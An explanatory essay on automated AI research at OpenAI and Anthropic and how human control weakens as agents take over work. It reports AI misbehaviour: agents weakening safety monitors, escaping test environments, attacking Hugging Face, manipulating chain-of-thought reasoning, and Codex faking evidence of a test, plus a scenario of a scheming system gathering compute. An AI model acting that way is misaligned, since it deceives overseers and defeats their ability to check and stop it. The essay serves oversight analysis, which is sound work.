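# Who Controls AI Systems That Do AI Research

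## Automated AI researchers and the question of who directs them

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research projects with little human help. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, and the leading AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones.

AI research differs from other work that companies automate because its product is AI. A system that does the research well can help build a more capable successor, which can help build the one after that. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human takes part. People in the field disagree about whether the full form will arrive and how fast progress would then become. But people have already begun handing research over to AI systems. This raises a problem of control even if the full form never arrives, because as people do less of the research, it becomes less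 clear who decides what it is for and who could stop it.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers start with pre-training, in which they collect an enormous body of text and other data and adjust a neural network's numerical settings, called weights, until the network predicts that data well. Post-training then makes the network useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. Both steps use a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, so companies test ideas in smaller experiments and use only the ones that work in large runs.

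The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to list everything that AI research involves. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The title refers to O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations, whose entries are too broad to show which parts of an AI researcher's job a machine could do.

In the first phase, people decide which questions deserve staff and compute. If an AI system takes this over, it decides, for example, whether next month's chips go to making a model better at writing code or to finding out why it misleads its testers. Design turns a question into an experiment with a hypothesis and a measure of success. Building means writing the code, gathering the data and making the reinforcement learning (RL) environments in which a model practices. AI systems already do a lot of this.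 *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made himself.

Epoch AI divides the run phase into three jobs: monitoring training runs and rescuing them when something goes wrong, keeping the chip clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. An AI system in charge of these jobs is the first to encounter a fault and may decide whether to repair a run or end it. Analysis involves drawing conclusions from the results, and a slanted interpretation misdirects the next round of experiments. Communication covers the memos and write-ups through which colleagues and managers learn what happened. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need such memos if they can pass results to each other in other ways. People would then lose one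 of their main ways of following the work.

A company that lets AI systems choose its experiments and analyse the results gives up much of its control over the direction of its research, even if its engineers still write some of the code. It keeps that control if the AI systems only build and run the experiments.

### Four stages of automation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are estimates by its staff, who call them quite subjective. Each rating applies to a single task, whereas a claim that AI "does AI research" can refer to any of four stages.

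The most modest form of automation is help with tasks. A researcher asks a model to write a function or explain an error, checks the answer and combines the results. This corresponds to ratings of up to 3 on Epoch AI's scale.

At the next level of automation, an AI system does whole tasks alone. The system is usually a research agent, an AI model that works through a research task in many steps, writing code and running experiments. A person has to choose the task well, then states the request and looks at the outcome. One machine-learning researcher told Toner and colleagues that on well-chosen tasks, models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. In Epoch AI's earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some researchers described jobs in which agents good at implementing and debugging experiments might take over half the working hours.

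A whole project is harder than a set of separate tasks because errors accumulate and the goal is often vague. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, the whole project comes out right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some idea of how far models still have to go. It tested leading models on a collection of the authors' organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

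The fourth stage is a closed loop, in which a model builds its successor and the successor takes over the research. Even if a company's agents complete whole projects, the loop is not closed as long as people choose the projects, grant the compute and decide which model to train.

Progress towards the later stages is hard to measure. Toner and colleagues describe the skills as a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that much of the evidence about those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

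### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of the closed loop is older than the technology. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument takes only a few sentences, and each step rests on an assumption.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. For the argument to begin, such a machine must be possible, and a single machine must be able to excel at everything.
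2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. The assumption is that thinking is the scarce ingredient in design. AI research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments to finish.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself. This assumes that there is room for improvement above it, and that outdoing any one designer is enough. Large teams build frontier models, so a machine could beat every member of a team and still fall short of the team.
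4. The better machine designs a better one again, and the result is an "intelligence explosion". Here Good assumes that the gains do not dwindle from one round to the next.
5. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Good attaches a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

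Whether recursive self-improvement becomes an explosion depends largely on the fourth step. Suppose each successor improves on its predecessor by the same amount, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the result is an explosion. The times are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the whole endless series fits into 24 months, although in practice some physical limit would end it sooner. If each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, the result is still recursive self-improvement but not an explosion. The times are 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, so the fourth successor arrives after roughly eight years.

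I. J. Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also expected such machines to design all the later ones, and said he was in no position to guess what principles they would use. If people cannot guess the principles of a design, they will have trouble checking it, and the docility his argument depends on then has to survive every round of redesign.

### From public release to use inside the company

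The early safety policies of AI companies centered on public release. A company tested whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon, and added safeguards before customers got access. This approach suits the risk of misuse by outsiders better than it suits research agents, which may do their most consequential work before anyone outside the company uses them.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, discuss internal deployment at length. They define it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the strongest systems to be used increasingly in this way. An AI system that can replace AI researchers supplies a company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the company may earn more by using it internally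 than by selling it. Holding it back also keeps it from competitors. The evidence available in 2025 was thin but consistent with this expectation. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence had declared that its only product would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

The same model can also be riskier inside a company than outside it. Customers get a version that has been through rounds of testing and refuses harmful requests, while researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer has. It might read the company's code and security arrangements, write the software that trains its successor, and merge that software into the codebase faster than any engineer can review it. Stix and colleagues point out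 that, without firm boundaries, such a system could even change the mechanisms people use to monitor, evaluate and stop it.

Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios. The first begins with a failure of alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend and acts on acceptable values. A company unwittingly gives research work to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues other goals. The system acquires compute and access as part of its normal work, and it helps build the next model before anyone detects the problem. The second scenario can occur without any fault in the AI. A company's research accelerates in private until the company holds economic and political power that nobody outside has noticed, and democratic institutions fail, slowly or suddenly. To guard against both, Stix and colleagues recommend tests for scheming before internal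 use, rules about which staff may use a system and for what, two supervisory bodies within the company, disclosure to selected government agencies, and emergency plans agreed with governments.

Much of this was conjecture, as they acknowledge. Outsiders had no evidence of what permissions companies gave their internal systems. That lack of evidence supports their case for disclosure, and the law did little to remedy it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes legal obligations as applying mainly when a company releases a system externally.

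### What the CSET workshop agreed on, and where it split

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a private day-and-a-half meeting of people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* reports on the meeting. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress and an early plateau. Because they disagreed about this, the points they did agree on carry some weight.

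Participants in the discussion agreed that frontier companies use their best models to build better ones, often before release, and that each generation takes on tasks people used to do. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, although their estimates of its likelihood varied widely. They also agreed that automation weakens oversight in two ways. People understand less of the research when they do less of it, and faster progress leaves everyone, from researchers to the public, less time to notice a problem and act. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies regret these effects.

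The split concerned the shape of future progress, and Toner and colleagues sort the possibilities into four models. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of the research, which makes it ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times faster. In the "fizzle" model, AI's share also grows, but each improvement takes more research effort than the last one provides, and capabilities level off. The third model applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Doing 90% of the research a hundred times faster makes the whole about nine times faster, and the total speed-up can't exceed ten times however fast that 90% becomes. People who expect an explosion answer that the share will not stay at 90%, because faster research will soon automate the rest. In the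 fourth model, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues doubt that data can settle the matter in advance. When a model struggles with a mouse and keyboard, one camp blames a basic limit on its intelligence, while the other blames poor software tools that someone will soon improve. The participants also disagreed about the effects outside the companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could change medicine or manufacturing. Such a delay would give governments time to respond.

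Participants generally supported more disclosure but did not agree on how much the law should require. Some with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded.

### How near superhuman AI researchers may be

A superhuman automated researcher would do AI research better than the best humans. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed their names to the claim that full automation of AI research was close.

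Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reached a similar view in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months, and systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence comes from the companies' own records. For example, daily AI spending by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. He relies more on an analogy with mathematics, where AI was failing high-school competition problems in 2024 and in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours.

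The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI systems prove things without showing much ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel agrees but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them by itself, whereas AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and persistent search through known ideas may be enough to find it. The analogy is weaker where experiments are expensive. A proof is right or wrong as it stands, but a training method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and only a large run will reveal the failure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

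Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He doubts the "software-only" loop, in which better AI systems get ever more progress from a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, perhaps ten years' worth in six months. The loop would have to produce many orders of magnitude of improvement before returns diminish, and Erdil finds the evidence for this insufficient. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagrees. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. The two agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to require a serious plan.

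### Four questions about control

People can lose control of AI research well before it is fully automated. Once a company's agents complete whole tasks, the company has already changed who reads the code and who notices when a run fails. Four questions can be used to compare the arrangements that companies and governments have made for controlling these systems.

The first question is who sets the aims. A manager may write a project's goal while an agent chooses every experiment under it, so we need to find out which decisions humans make. The measure of success matters as much as the stated goal, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well.

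Another question is who can see the work: the researcher who gave the instruction, the company's safety staff, an outside auditor, a government or the public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. These figures would show the pace of the work, but not what a particular agent did on a particular day.

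To stop an automated AI researcher, someone must notice the need in time, have the authority to act, and have the technical means to do it. Often no one person or institution meets all three conditions. An engineer may be able to end a training run but have no say over the research programme, while a government may be able to delay a model's release but have no power over what the model does inside the company before then.

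After an AI system is released publicly, users and journalists find faults, and companies often respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds no such outside pressure when companies use AI systems internally. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace within the company. If one agent designed an experiment, another reviewed the code and a manager approved a summary of both, it is unclear whether the manager, the team that built the agents or the executives who decided to rely on them are responsible for a fault in the next model.

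## OpenAI's research agents and the decisions people still make

OpenAI has published detailed figures about its research agents and a list of the decisions it says people still make. On September 6, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

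Under this definition a person still has to choose the task, specify it and direct the work, so the intern does whole tasks but not whole projects. Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and then judged its own success.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If Kahn is right, people would hand over part of the choice of research aims to the system in moving from intern to researcher. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

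### What OpenAI measured in September

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. OpenAI measured running time, not output, although Kahn describes the new ratio as more than three days of research output per human day. OpenAI also counted everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

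AI use varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the API prices outside customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The heaviest users therefore have far more agent work to check than the average researcher.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at each task, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The tasks were grouped by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. People were still steering much of the longer work, although the count of interventions doesn't distinguish fixing a typing error from changing the plan.

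OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category had grown since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits the claim that people set the direction, but it is weak evidence because the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A one-page plan may redirect a month of research and take thousands of pages of code to carry out.

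Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Agents now do much of this troubleshooting, so attendance has fallen and one team has ended its sessions. This saves time, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice when several projects have the same strange fault.

### What changed by November

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results. Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

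Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The 79% figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed faults, which are much worse because monitoring is how a company learns that a run has gone wrong.

The median researcher's daily use also rose, to $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. Part of the increase may come from more expensive models rather than more work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. That looks like nearly double the August figure, but OpenAI may have calculated the two differently.

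OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose that agents always complete 60% of the easy tasks in the two-to-four-hour group and 10% of the hard ones. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and the share of delegated tasks that are easy rises from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. Better delegation would then account for the whole reported rise. A shift that large is unlikely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI released stronger models during those months and had seen researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But the figures cannot show how much of the rise came from better models.

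Success "without human intervention" is also an awkward measure of human control. It goes up when an agent needs no help, which is what OpenAI wants to know, but also when an agent needed correcting, nobody looked, and the classifier missed the problem.

### Running time is not discovery

More agent activity has not obviously produced a matching increase in research. In September OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but noted that its compute had also grown. Two months later, in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, read OpenAI's newer charts as showing that researchers' use of coding tools had increased by about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, or something other than agent labour, such as compute or people's time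 to think about results, may now be limiting research.

Who came up with the ideas is more closely tied to discovery than either measure is. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor work. According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

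Outsiders disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using compute it had not yet exploited. gw does not claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

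### The decisions that OpenAI reserves for people

According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Some evidence suggests that people do set priorities. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, measured by OpenAI in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to new hires and staff who changed jobs within the company, and partly to the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's managers also paused some training that summer, so they can still stop work.

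Decisions about whether to scale or deploy a model are few, and senior people can spend days on each. But every experiment produces results to judge, and the number of results grows with the number of agents. Human control is therefore likely to weaken first in judging results. That will also weaken control over scaling and deployment, because executives base those decisions on results that somebody else has judged.

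### Piper's argument about attention

The journalist Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the companies intend to reduce oversight, whatever they say about keeping people in charge. They want AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people review results and reports and try to check that the systems are still on task. A company can add agents as fast as it adds compute, but it can't increase human attention as quickly, so people will have to rely on AI systems to tell them what is happening in the data centres.

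Piper describes a future head of research who receives a report on the next generation of models, then another before finishing the first. According to a summary written by an AI, the agents have done two years of work in two weeks, but nobody is sure whether to trust that AI.

OpenAI's own data support the premise that agent work is growing much faster than human attention. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, an increase far greater than any gain in how fast people can read. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, which would also leave the team with 40% fewer reviewers.

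Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes similar evidence from an outside study of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex. AI judges estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours' worth of work by that estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. An engineer who submits that much work in a day cannot have checked it as closely as work written by hand.

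OpenAI has not published how long its researchers spend on review, so suppose a researcher reviews agents' work for two hours a day. At 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, each agent-hour gets 120 ÷ 24.8, or about 4.8 minutes of review. The table also includes the November figure and a tenfold increase on the August figure.

| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | Agent-hours | Review time per agent-hour | Review time for a four-hour agent run |
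|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 24.8 | 4.8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 5.7 | 45.6 | 2.6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 31 | 248 | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

Nineteen minutes may be enough for a researcher to read the main changes and rerun a test, while two minutes is enough to read a summary and click a button.

The fall in review minutes does not by itself prove that control is disappearing. The head of a laboratory with 300 staff directs it without checking every hour of their work. Many agent-hours also need little review, such as those an agent spends watching a healthy training run.

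However, the comparison with a laboratory depends on things that agents may lack. Employees check one another, and they differ enough that one often catches what another missed, whereas a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spot. Employees can also refuse, complain or resign, and they have reputations to protect. A director can rely on summaries because many of the staff have reasons to object to a false one.

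Piper's argument is therefore strongest if a company multiplies its agents without building comparable checks among them. Its prediction of timing is weaker. Piper says full automation is planned for "next spring", but OpenAI's published date for an automated AI researcher is a year later, and agents still needed frequent correction in the summer of 2026.

### When approval stops being a decision

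A person can remain responsible for every approval and still have almost no effect. Their approval is a real decision only if they would probably have rejected the work had it been bad.

Suppose that 10% of the agents' results contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer approves 98% of the sound results and 20% of the faulty ones, so about 2% of the approved results are faulty. A hurried reviewer also approves 98% of the sound results but approves 95% of the faulty ones, so 9.7% of the approved results are faulty, almost the same as the 10% the company would get with no reviewer. The company's records look the same in both cases, with a person's name beside each result.

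A researcher with plenty of time may still check a result no better than the hurried reviewer, because they don't understand it or have no evidence except the agent's own account. Rejecting a result also gets harder as more work depends on it. If agents have built forty experiments on a result before anyone reviews it, rejecting it means throwing away all forty, and a tired manager will look for reasons to approve it.

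Companies could test how well reviewers catch faults by slipping known ones into their work and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch hardly any, the company should either run fewer agents or stop describing their approval as a safeguard.

### What sampling and summaries can restore

People who cannot read everything can read a random sample. Suppose agents finish 100 tasks a day and a researcher thoroughly checks ten of them, chosen at random. If a tenth of all tasks contain a fault that the researcher would recognise, a day's sample includes at least one faulty task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and five days' samples almost always do. A company can therefore use sampling to learn how good its agents' work usually is, with far less work than a full review.

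Spot-checking does much less against a rare fault with serious consequences. If one task that day would disable a safety monitor, there is a 90% chance that the researcher never opens it. A company has to identify such changes in advance and have people check every one. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on October 20 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

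Summaries also let a person compare many projects and choose between them, which is most of what setting priorities requires. But a person can't tell from a summary alone whether it is true. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer danluu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and said it had written a test that confirmed the answer. Asked for proof, it produced a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. danluu then repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had faked the evidence in an artificial browser environment. The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still thought the exercise had saved a huge amount of time.

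Agents have become much more capable since then, so the error rate of a 2025 model is weak evidence of today's. But danluu's remedy, which was to stop looking at the agent's evidence and gather some independently, would still work. A company can do this for a sample of its results by having someone rerun the experiment or read the raw logs. Asking a second agent takes less effort, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

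Even honest work needs this sort of checking, because later work builds on it. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised fourteen of the manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Errors are easier to find in mathematics because a reader can check a proof line by line. In AI research, a similar error could go unnoticed for months in a training method that seems to work.

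Until recently, reviewers could also turn to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any out. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far companies can trust their monitoring, and argues that they must not scale beyond what they are confident is safe.

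In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They could test whether OpenAI's own reviewers catch faults, but four small groups cannot make up for a shortage of human attention across the daily work.

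OpenAI has also made it faster to stop that work. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that the company can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The automatic stop covers a danger OpenAI anticipated. For any other problem, a person has to notice it before giving the order, which may take days or weeks if nobody has read the work.

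It would be unfair to blame the researcher who approved a faulty result after a two-minute look if the company gave nobody time to look longer. Somebody at OpenAI decides how many agents each researcher may run and how much of the agents' work a person must read. That decision isn't on the company's list, although it determines how much the others matter. Courts may soon have to consider who is responsible. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards.

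## An outside measurement of how much AI speeds research at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives these figures and adds that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

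Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without regard to quality. An agent that writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100 triples the count without getting more done. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company suspects that the true gain was somewhat smaller. Such self-reports are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

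Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, but it has tested one small part of research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement,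 so the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the staff.

In September, Anthropic published a chart that sorts its AI research and development by level of automation. Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and none had yet reached Level 5, the highest level.

Like OpenAI's counts of agent-workdays, these figures don't show whether the company's models are improving any faster. METR tried to measure the improvement itself.

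### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which includes test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR had to rely heavily on numbers the company produced.

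METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text AI companies charge by, and METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). During the same weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A high estimate could have impressed investors and made a slowdown look more urgent, but it could also have attracted regulators.

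On November 5 the group published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How test scores become a speed-up of 1.9

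No single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can track two years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard benchmark and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model.

The usual method, item response theory, comes from the design of school examinations. In a common version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))). On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, and one at 180 scores 95%. Another ten points of capability add only three percentage points, so a harder benchmark is needed to tell the best models apart. Software fits C, D and s to all the known scores at once. This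 works even if not every model has a score on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks used for different models.

METR used Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI maintains. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. The slope after the bend is then divided by the slope before it. For example, scores that rose by 15 points a year before the bend and 28.5 points a year after it would give a ratio of 1.9. METR estimates that same ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before.

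The interval reflects the uncertainty from having few, noisy scores, but not the uncertainty from the choice of method. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Why the estimate moves

The conclusion depends largely on which models are included. Someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that this argument fails once Anthropic's recent internal models are counted. Adding them also raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from the system card Anthropic published with a Haiku model, to 1.9. Outsiders could not have calculated the higher estimate because they didn't have the internal models' scores.

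A one-off jump can also make progress look faster than its normal pace. A company that usually gains 15 points a year will gain 21 in a year when an unusually large model adds 6 more, even though its normal pace hasn't changed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later. dprkay made these plots quickly, with help from a Claude model, but they suggest that a single jump explains only part of the acceleration. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about double only recently.

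A bend also doesn't show what caused it, because a new training method can bend the line as sharply as AI researchers might. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly the change METR found at Anthropic. That earlier bend roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

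When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case its old trend line is too flat and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the comparison. At 1.4, Anthropic would have made about 17 months' progress in a year, compared with 23 months at 1.9.

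### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. If the pace has instead risen to 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3.

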